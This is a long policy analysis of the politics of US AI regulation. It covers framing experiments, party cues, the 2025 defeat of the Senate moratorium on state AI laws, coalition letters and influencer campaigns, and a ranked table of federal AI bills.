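Fairness is missing from the table because it is a poor argument to take to Republicans. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about how developers should adjust AI systems' output. In both countries, people supported accuracy and safety most strongly and were more cautious about correcting bias. The survey covered AI output rather than legal requirements, but the US president's ban on federal purchases of "woke" AI has made the word "bias" even harder to use.

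### What experiments have found

Finding out which arguments change people's minds requires an experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and compare their opinions afterwards. Campaign groups more often publish polls, which show only which arguments people like. For example, Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned polling project, has reported that an approach to data centres that protects consumers is more popular than an anti-data-centre one, but this doesn't show whether either message would persuade somebody who disagreed.

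Few academic experiments have tested AI policy messages. Nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of the seven framings among Republicans, so any claim that child safety gains ten points more support than national security is a guess.

Critics of the AI safety movement often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and advocates worry about this too. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. The main result measures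 concern among participants of all political views, so it doesn't show how much such messages would change support among Republicans. But it suggests that a group can campaign on chatbots and extinction at the same time without one message undermining the other.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff ran a rare experiment on politicians, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 state legislators, randomly assigning them to receive either a story about AI's effects or expert information. The story attracted about as much interest as the expert information, so an advocate in a short meeting with a legislator can reasonably start with a story about someone AI has harmed. But a legislator who opens an email may still not vote for a bill.

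The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer have studied a more ambitious technique called moral reframing, which means defending a policy by appealing to the values of its opponents. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), they found that conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay Americans were proud and patriotic citizens. Liberals were more supportive of military spending when the argument for it was based on fairness, namely that the armed forces give poor people a chance to advance. People rarely reframe their arguments this way unprompted. Fewer than one in ten liberals who tried to persuade conservatives appealed to a conservative value.

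The theory predicts that Republicans would be more willing to support an AI testing bill if its sponsor talked about protecting families and the country rather than about inequality. This is plausible but untested for AI bills. Participants in these experiments also read a single message with no opposing argument, whereas a senator's voters would soon hear opponents say that the bill helps China.

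A campaign could run its own test, but it would need a large sample. If 53% of Republicans support a bill without any message, reliably detecting a five-point gain takes about 1,550 Republicans in each group. Testing all seven arguments against a control group would take about 12,400. A survey of 750 Republicans, split in half, could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points, which is more than a short message is likely to achieve. A sponsor therefore has little reason to trust a consultant's claim, based on a small poll, that one phrase works best.

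### What changes when the president takes a side

A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands that voters use to decide what to think. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without a cue, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which plan their own party supported, they mostly followed the party, even if that meant conservatives backing generous benefits. They said they had based their views on the plan's details.

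Cohen's result suggests that Republican support for a bill would fall if Trump attacked it by name, however well its sponsor had chosen the argument. Support would rise quickly if he endorsed the bill, even among people who had recently called the same idea socialism.

A later experiment leaves more room for persuasion. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes telling them that Trump or Biden disagreed. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), they report that the leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but that the argument worked about as well whether or not people were told that position. A good argument is therefore still worth making when the president opposes a bill, though it doesn't cancel his opposition. For example, if Trump's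 opposition lowered Republican support for a bill by ten points and a good argument raised it by four, support would fall by six points instead of ten.

On September 14, 2026, Trump dismissed the need for AI guardrails, which created a rough natural test of whether Republican voters would follow him. An online poll of 1,007 likely voters began the next day. *Trump and AI* (2026), which reports the results, found that 73% of Republicans put safety first on AI and 18% put innovation first. About ten days later, AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Neither result suggests that Republicans quickly came to agree with him, but neither pollster had asked the same people before his remarks, and many respondents may not have heard about the remarks.

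The September poll also shows why this could change. In it, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 42% were unsure and 18% disapproved. When asked what Trump prioritised on AI, 42% of them chose innovation, 28% chose safety and 30% weren't sure. Republicans are less likely to follow Trump's position if they don't know what it is, and his signing of a safety accord two weeks later can't have made it clearer. A campaign against one particular bill would give them a much clearer cue.

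Trust in the government to regulate AI already depends on which party is in power. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, that share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it is still a large partisan divide.

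A bill's sponsor therefore has most to gain from moral reframing before Trump takes a position, and should spend some of that time trying to keep him neutral. The sponsor can accurately describe a duty to hire an auditor as Trump's own accord with a deadline added, which gives Republicans a favourable cue. If Trump still opposes the bill, better slogans are unlikely to save it, and the sponsor will need Republicans willing to defy him.

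### Whether a borrowed argument distorts the law

Some supporters of AI safety object to choosing arguments for their appeal to Republicans, especially those about national security. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could encourage companies and governments to cut corners on safety. An advocate who says that America must test its models to stay ahead of China has accepted that staying ahead is the goal. If a test takes three months, opponents can cite the same goal to argue for abolishing it.

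The June 2026 order gives the objection some support. The security argument led to it quickly, but the order covers only models that are good at hacking. It might never cover a system that escaped its developers' control but wasn't very good at hacking.

Advocates who use the security argument reply that a law's text matters more than the speeches made for it. Senators can vote for a testing duty for different reasons, whether they fear China, bioweapons or the end of the world, and the developer has to run the same tests. The China polls suggest that most voters still support safety rules after hearing about the rivalry. The argument would also stay in the debate if advocates stopped using it, because opponents of regulation use it often.

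The reply is convincing when the sponsor already has a text and wants more votes for it. It is weaker when officials or committee staff write the text later, because they will probably define the problem as the campaign did. A sponsor can reduce that risk by drafting the main clause first and checking which arguments support all of it. For example, a sponsor can present a clause on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control to China hawks as a security measure, provided they know it covers loss of control. If they want that part removed, the sponsor will learn this before the committee meets. Arguing from child safety carries the same risk. A senator who wants model testing but talks only about teenagers and chatbots may end up with a law on age checks.

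## Building a coalition: the defeat of the 2025 moratorium

On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The White House, Republican leaders in both chambers and several of the largest technology companies had backed the ban. Conservatives and progressives defeated it together, but blocking such a ban is much easier than passing new regulation.

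### Who pays and who benefits

According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory that industries capture their regulators. In the book that followed in 1980, he sorted proposals by who would bear their costs and who would benefit. A cost or benefit is concentrated if it falls heavily on a few people or firms, and diffuse if it spreads thinly over many.

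| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name for the politics | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | A rule that makes AI developers pay record labels |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial | Compulsory safety tests for a few frontier developers |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client | A ban on state AI laws |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian | Retraining for any worker, paid for from general taxes |

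People mostly organise only when they have a lot at stake, so client politics, which benefits a small group at everyone else's expense, is easy to win while it stays quiet. Stanford GSB's course notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), list river and harbour projects as an example. One district gets a harbour and each taxpayer loses a few cents. Entrepreneurial politics, which includes most bills on frontier models, is harder because the firms that would lose out fight back and the public barely notices what it would gain. Wilson thought such measures needed an "entrepreneur" who could use a scandal or crisis to rouse people, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s.

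Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) stresses that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy. Passing a law and repealing it are different changes, because some people come to rely on a law once it exists. The scheme is better for sorting proposals than for forecasting. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, DeLong found the nine case studies "a bit shapeless".

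### Bootleggers and Baptists

Members of a coalition may want the same rule for different reasons. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

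Yandle's 1999 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. Baptists supply a public reason for the rule, while bootleggers supply money and care about its details. For example, a 1977 law made new coal-fired power plants install costly scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups as well as eastern producers of dirty coal, because their western rivals lost the advantage of having cleaner coal.

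Opponents of AI regulation like this theory. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used it to explain calls for AI rules, with people sincerely worried about AI as the Baptists. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance made a similar point in Paris in February 2025, when he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. However, the theory explains why a rule passes, and a rule that makes somebody money may still be a good one.

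Campaigns against rules can also combine commercial interests with a moral argument. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. Its supporters' moral argument was the need to beat China. Its opponents included religious groups and parents, as well as Nashville's country music industry, which wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI copies of singers' voices.

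### A quiet start in the House

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute first proposed a moratorium in 2024, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Ted Cruz floated the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. That month the House passed a ten-year version as part of the tax bill. Woolf reports that opposition picked up only after the vote.

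At that stage the moratorium was close to pure client politics. It would have spared a few companies a lot of trouble. The people who stood to lose were those whom future state laws might have protected, and most of them had no idea of it. The commentator Anton Leicht argues that the technology industry's allies on the right do best with requests that few other groups care about. AI used to be such an issue, but it now affects jobs and child safety, where the industry has to fight or bargain with more powerful groups.

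Because the tax bill went through reconciliation, the moratorium needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But a flat ban on enforcing state laws would probably have violated the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget measures out of such bills.

### How $500 million became $42 billion

Cruz's solution was to make the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted new money for AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. On June 22 the Senate parliamentarian advised that this version met the Byrd Rule, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Cruz issued revised text on June 25 with $500 million in new funding, as MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025) reported.

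Linking the moratorium to BEAD funding solved the procedural problem but created a political one. BEAD already had about $42 billion, much of which states were still waiting to spend, and campaigners warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its entire share. Axios concluded that Cruz's manoeuvre had "backfired". Cruz denied that the older money was at risk, but he and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, were still arguing about it on June 30, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

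The final version of the clause, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), partly supports both sides. A state that turned down the new money could regulate AI as it liked. If a state took any of the new money and then enforced a forbidden law, the Commerce Department could cancel "grant funds awarded" to it, and nothing in the clause limited those words to the $500 million. The campaigners' warning was too broad, because they often left out that a state would first have to accept the new money, but Cruz's denial is hard to reconcile with the wording. If both sums were divided equally among 50 states, each would gain $10 million and put about $850 million at risk.

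In Wilson's terms, Cruz had turned a diffuse cost into a concentrated one. Every state's broadband office knew how much federal money it was expecting, while few governors could have estimated what their states would lose by giving up future AI laws.

### The letters

StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, had already written to Congress opposing the moratorium. A letter on behalf of the nation's states, cities and counties followed on June 26, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers. Forty state attorneys general also objected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Senator Cantwell, describes opposition by organisations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

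The letter from 17 Republican governors (2025), dated June 27, probably mattered most, because the votes in doubt were Republican. It was addressed to John Thune and Mike Johnson, and the governors of their home states, South Dakota and Louisiana, both signed it. So did the governor of Tennessee, Senator Marsha Blackburn's home state. The governors named laws they wanted to keep, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies disclose when someone is talking to an AI. They complained that Congress was "burying" the provision and asking states to wait for federal rules that did not yet exist.

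Their letter doesn't mention broadband. They may have thought an argument from principle would sound better than one about a grant, but the omission is a reason to doubt that the $42 billion alone explains the defeat.

The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies. Davis told the Associated Press that he had also texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, while David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed for the moratorium. Trump seems to have mostly followed Davis's advice. Cruz says Trump praised a later compromise in a private call, but after the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House said the president was "fully supportive" of the bill without it.

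### A deal that lasted less than a day

Blackburn was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, so Cruz tried to win her over. On June 29 they agreed to cut the ban from ten years to five and to exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. The second exemption was meant to cover Tennessee's law on singers' voices.

The exemptions covered only general laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", and nobody could say in advance what that meant. If a state made chatbot companies check their users' ages, for example, that would burden them, but a court would have to decide whether the burden was undue. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the wording might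 lead to many lawsuits.

Other members of the coalition got nothing from the deal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which wanted to keep state rules on self-driving cars. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* called the deal's language reasonable but noted that each exemption encourages another interest group to ask for its own.

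Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. She withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement published by Tech Policy Press, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

Blackburn could turn to Cantwell, who had held an online event with her and the attorneys general of their two states on June 18. On June 30, Cantwell and the Democrat Ed Markey filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Blackburn and Cantwell then jointly proposed the same amendment. A sponsor who hopes to attract a wavering member of the other party can do the same by building the relationship early and having a text ready.

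### Cruz's account

Cruz explained the defeat on the Senate floor shortly before the vote. "Our deal would have passed easily," he said, until "the other side backed out". He blamed "outside interests" and listed people and groups he said hated the moratorium, including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical leftwing groups".

Outside pressure clearly affected Blackburn, but much of it came from the right. Brown and O'Brien (2025) note in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him. Thierer, who wanted the moratorium as much as Cruz did, told the Associated Press that Republicans' hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". His explanation fits the evidence better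 than Cruz's.

It is less clear whether the deal would have passed. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the deal, Cruz could lose three Republicans and rely on Vance to break the tie. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, and Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, lists Susan Collins among the senators who offered the amendment to remove the ban. If all four had voted against the deal, it would have failed even with Blackburn's support. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone realised "the votes weren't there". But some of the four might have accepted a five-year moratorium. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said that only hours earlier the measure had looked as if it might survive.

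### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". A voice vote doesn't record how each senator voted, and the well-known vote count exists only because Blackburn asked for a roll call.

By then nobody had a reason to vote for the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it, although he had earlier warned that any Republican who did so would be giving "a massive gift to communist China", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The real opposition was better estimated at 52 than at the 99 who voted for removal, counting the 47 members of the Democratic caucus and the five Republicans who had publicly broken with Cruz. Even 52 may be too high, because it assumes every Democrat would have voted for removal if the vote had been close.

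The tax bill's narrow margin helped the moratorium's opponents, because hiding a measure in a must-pass bill works best when the bill has votes to spare. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed the final version 218 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene was among the House members who threatened to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in. Republican leaders could not risk losing many votes on Trump's main bill over a clause about AI, and Trump wanted the bill by July 4.

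The moratorium's opponents also had an easier task than anyone trying to pass a rule, because they only had to agree that the moratorium should be removed. State laws already existed, so the country music industry and the road safety groups each had something definite to lose. With a new duty on frontier developers, the developers would instead have something definite to lose and would be defending the status quo.

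Fifty-two senators can remove a clause from a reconciliation bill, but they are eight short of the 60 needed to get an ordinary bill past a filibuster.

### The September 2026 letter

On September 16, 2026, with AI incidents in the news and senators negotiating over a frontier bill, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. It asks for three things that any federal framework should contain:

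1. Mandatory, enforceable safety standards that the government sets, with no power for AI companies to write their own.
2. Compulsory and independent audits of advanced models.
3. A federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

Many of the organisations work mainly on AI safety, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen represent consumers, and Common Sense Media works on children's safety. Common Cause and Issue One usually campaign on elections and money in politics. The most clearly conservative groups are the Institute for Family Studies and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose leader came from the Tea Party. The only elected official is Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly.

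No governor, attorney general or Republican politician signed the request for binding federal standards. Nor did any trade union or church, the Heritage Foundation, or Humans First, the group behind the May letter from Trump's allies. Some may not have been asked, and organisations often prefer to send their own letters. But the people who had most influence on Republican senators in 2025 did not sign, and many of them have little reason to. Governors who fought the federal government for the right to regulate AI, for example, would gain nothing obvious from federal regulation.

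The signatories kept their list of demands short. They say that whistleblower protections and extra safety rules for children's chatbots "deserve Congress's attention", but leave both out of their minimum demands. Yet the letter cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, and several signatories exist mainly to protect children. The letter doesn't mention subjects such as jobs, data centres, chip exports and legal liability. Nor does it call for a pause, although the Future of Life Institute called for one in 2023 and another signatory, Malo Bourgon, leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The most likely reason for these omissions is that Consumer Reports would not have signed a call for a halt, and that each added demand would have lost somebody's signature.

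The letter also doesn't define an "advanced" model, choose the agency that would set the standards or suggest a penalty. These are the hardest drafting questions, and a bill has to settle them all, but twenty organisations can agree on "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" without settling any. Thune, one of the two leaders the letter addressed, wanted voluntary testing and little discretion for officials, so he would have had to change his mind on the main points. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. There is no sign that the letter caused this or changed anyone's position.

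### Attacks on a coalition's funding

Opponents of a cross-party coalition often try to persuade one side that the other controls it. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* examined how Encode AI and the Secure AI Project had promoted bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that would make AI companies publish safety plans.

Most of the evidence about Encode AI and the Secure AI Project comes from public records. The two groups hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska within days of each other, and spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March. A Republican introduced the Nebraska bill in mid-January, shortly after their lobbyists had registered. In Utah, Encode AI gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who introduced a similar bill days later. Encode also paid for a favourable poll and quoted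 the results in mass text messages to voters. Its founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors, but its leader spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz funds.

Encode AI replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties at every level of government. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support Republican and Democratic legislators, and that elected officials often approached it because the public wants guardrails.

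The records show that two groups worked together and got involved before the bills appeared, which is how most lobbying works. They don't show that the Republican sponsors disagreed with the bills they introduced. The donation to Fiefia was still at least a tactical mistake, because its timing let a hostile reader assume that the group had bought the bill. The Secure AI Project's silence about its donors does similar damage, since Republican allies can't answer questions about the money.

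The campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill to let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries, made the same accusation on much weaker evidence. On January 15, 2026, the day after Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking the bill on X. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared their posts. Seven accounts claimed in some form that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and three warned that it would empower the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Two typed "AI" with a lower-case L instead of a capital I, which suggests they copied from a shared text. One said that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored the bill, although its sponsor, Brian Mast, and all its cosponsors were Republicans.

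Several of the accounts had apparently taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservatives to post. Model Republic, published by the AI watchdog the Midas Project, says this doesn't prove that anyone paid for these posts or that Influenceable was involved. Activists who know each other could have shared a list of talking points without being paid. Nvidia had the most obvious interest in stopping the bill, but neither it nor Influenceable answered questions. Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, reposted one of the attacks with the word "Correct".

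A month later Tyler Johnston, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, found a similar burst of posts against a Florida bill on data centres. Payment is better documented in another case. A WIRED report, reproduced by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), found that lifestyle influencers had posted paid messages about American leadership in AI for the group Build American AI. They labelled the posts as advertisements but didn't name the sponsor. Both sides of the AI debate therefore have funding that the public can't easily trace.

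A bill's sponsor can prepare for such attacks. Mast's bill had Republican committee chairs as cosponsors and the support of the conservative think tank American Compass, so the claim that it came from Democrats was easy to disprove. Microsoft also endorsed the bill, possibly out of self-interest, since it buys many advanced chips and might find them easier to get if fewer went to China. Such an ally is useful if the sponsor discloses that interest before an opponent does.

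### Disputes over what to trade away

The 2025 coalition never had to decide what it would accept in place of the moratorium, and its members would have disagreed. Steyer objected that the ban took away state protections "while offering nothing in return at the federal level". Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed online safety and privacy laws of its own. Both positions are compatible with a deal in which strong federal rules replace state ones, and Blackburn has since proposed a single federal rulebook. The governors objected to losing their powers at all. Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator, took a position in between, telling the Associated Press that she wanted limited federal rules on national security and interstate commerce, with states free to deal with anything that affected their residents.

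Supporters of preemption know about this division. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for technology, said after the defeat that "we're still gonna work it". When the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that combined federal duties with preemption, people within the movement for AI rules attacked it. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* presented the draft as a revival of the moratorium.

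The September 2026 letter, which the Tech Oversight Project signed, takes the same side by insisting that states stay free to add their own rules. That keeps the signatories together but rules out their best offer to free-market Republicans, who want uniform rules more than almost anything else. A coalition that might consider uniform rules would do better to decide privately, before talks begin, which state laws it could give up and what it would need in return. Otherwise opponents can approach its members one at a time, as Cruz did with Blackburn.

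## Choosing the kind of restriction to propose

The coalition that beat the 2025 moratorium never had to agree on a restriction to propose. Anyone who wants a restriction from a light-touch government has to decide how much to ask for, and Congress's record since January 2025 gives some guidance. The table ranks ten kinds of restriction, from least to most, by how much each would require of the companies that develop AI models.

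| Restriction | Leading federal text | Sponsors | Latest stage | Main opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bans on specific harms | Take It Down Act | Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Law since May 19, 2025; House vote 409–2 | Digital rights groups |
| 2. Protection from data-centre power costs | Ratepayer Protection Act | Gabe Evans (R), Kathy Castor (D) | Passed the House 417–3, September 16, 2026 | Data-centre industry |
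| 3. Chip export controls | AI OVERWATCH Act | Brian Mast (R), Jim Banks (R) | House committee 42–2, January 21, 2026; in the defence bill, December 8 | David Sacks, and Nvidia for most of 2026 |
| 4. Chatbot rules for minors | GUARD Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Senate committee 22–0, April 2026 | Technology companies |
| 5. Transparency and incident reporting | Thune–Klobuchar frontier bill | John Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Talks stalled, September 29, 2026 | Democrats who want compulsory testing |
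| 6. Outside audits | FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Introduced July 2026; no floor vote | Defenders of state laws |
| 7. Testing before release | Energy Department testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sponsors pressed for a vote, September 2026 | Thune, who prefers voluntary tests |
| 8. Liability | A clause in the SAFE AI Act | Three House members, one a Republican | Discussion draft, December 2026 | President Trump |
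| 9. Licensing | MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Before the Senate, December 2026; no vote | President Trump |
| 10. Limits on the pace of development | Sanders–Casar bill | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Proposed in 2026; no vote | Speaker Mike Johnson |

The order is partly a matter of judgement. Liability is the hardest to place, because it costs developers nothing until somebody wins a case against them, and then it could cost a great deal. Export controls come third because they restrict chip makers and barely affect the companies that train models.

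The restrictions in the first four rows have progressed much further than the other six. Each of the four has cleared a congressional committee with no more than two votes against, and none would stop an American company training a powerful model or releasing it to adults. The other six would regulate how developers build, check or release their models, and by early December 2026 none of them had passed either chamber. Republican sponsorship extends slightly further down the table, since Hawley backs compulsory testing, but the leading proposals on licensing and the pace of development come from Schiff, Sanders and Casar.

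Cost to developers only partly explains which restrictions advance. Export controls could cost Nvidia billions of dollars but are close to becoming law, while chatbot rules for minors are further from passing even though almost no one in Congress openly opposes them.

### A large majority for a small duty

*House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) describes the Ratepayer Protection Act as the House Republicans' signature response to the cost of data centres before the midterms. The Speaker's press release, *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), claimed that the Act "ensures" companies building data centres are responsible for the electricity and upgrades they need.

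The bill would do much less than that. As Money Talks News' *House Takes ‘Small Step’ to Shield Americans’ Energy Bills From Data Centers* (2026) pointed out, state regulators would only have to consider making data centres pay their full power costs. They could reject the idea and still comply. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) cited the research firm ClearView Energy Partners, which expected the bill to "largely reinforce" states' growing adoption of special tariffs for very large customers.

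Even this drew opposition from the data-centre industry, which objected to late changes in committee (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*), though the committee's vote was unanimous. The 417 votes show that members wanted to side with people who pay electricity bills, but they are weak evidence that the same members would impose a real cost on the industry.

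### Why popular chatbot bills have not become law

The GUARD Act passed its committee 22–0, and on August 5, 2026 another Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). That bill was one of four proposals the committee advanced that day to protect children from addictive design features and AI chatbots.

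Congress has too many overlapping bills on children's online safety. In June the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a framework for chatbot safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In July the Democrat Andy Kim and the Republican Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). The House has passed a package of online safety bills that several senators call "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A senator who wants a law in 2027 would probably do more good by merging these bills than by writing another.

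The bills also differ in method. As introduced in October 2025, the GUARD Act would have required chatbot companies to verify their users' ages and keep minors off AI companions. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that age checks and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The objection to age checks deserves an answer, because a company can't identify children without also checking adults.

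Companies have mostly avoided arguing against child safety itself. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. A company that wins such an exemption can support the bill in public while changing little about how it operates.

### Why the Take It Down Act passed

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of the victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty, which took effect in May 2026.

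Almost nobody was willing to defend the conduct the bill bans, and victims could describe the harm themselves. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her into fake nudes. She campaigned for the bill with Cruz, her senator. Legislators could quickly understand what had happened to her without having to judge a forecast about future AI systems.

The Senate passed the bill without objection in December 2024 and again in February 2025. Melania Trump met with victims at the Capitol on March 3, and her husband endorsed the bill in his address to Congress the next day. Because the Senate had already acted, her support has probably received too much credit for its decision. Her help is more likely to have mattered in the House, which had let the first version die and where a Republican Speaker controlled the schedule. The House passed the bill in April.

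AI developers had little reason to resist the bill because it places no new duty on companies that make image generators. It penalises the person who publishes an image and makes the platform that hosts it responsible for removal. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap supported the bill, and large platforms already had staff and software for removing content.

The main objections concerned free speech, and the usual arguments over innovation and China hardly came up. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the 48-hour deadline and weak protection against false complaints would lead platforms to delete lawful material. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, one of two House Republicans who voted no, called the bill a slippery slope.

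A frontier AI bill can copy some of this by defining a narrow harm and putting the duty on companies that already have the staff to meet it. Its supporters can't easily find a victim like Elliston Berry to campaign for it, because the worst harms it aims to prevent haven't happened to anyone.

### Why chip exports divide Republicans

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, arguing that Congress should oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025). The bill set two thresholds for a chip's power. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold, and Congress could block that licence by joint resolution. It would be illegal to sell chips above the higher threshold to countries of concern.

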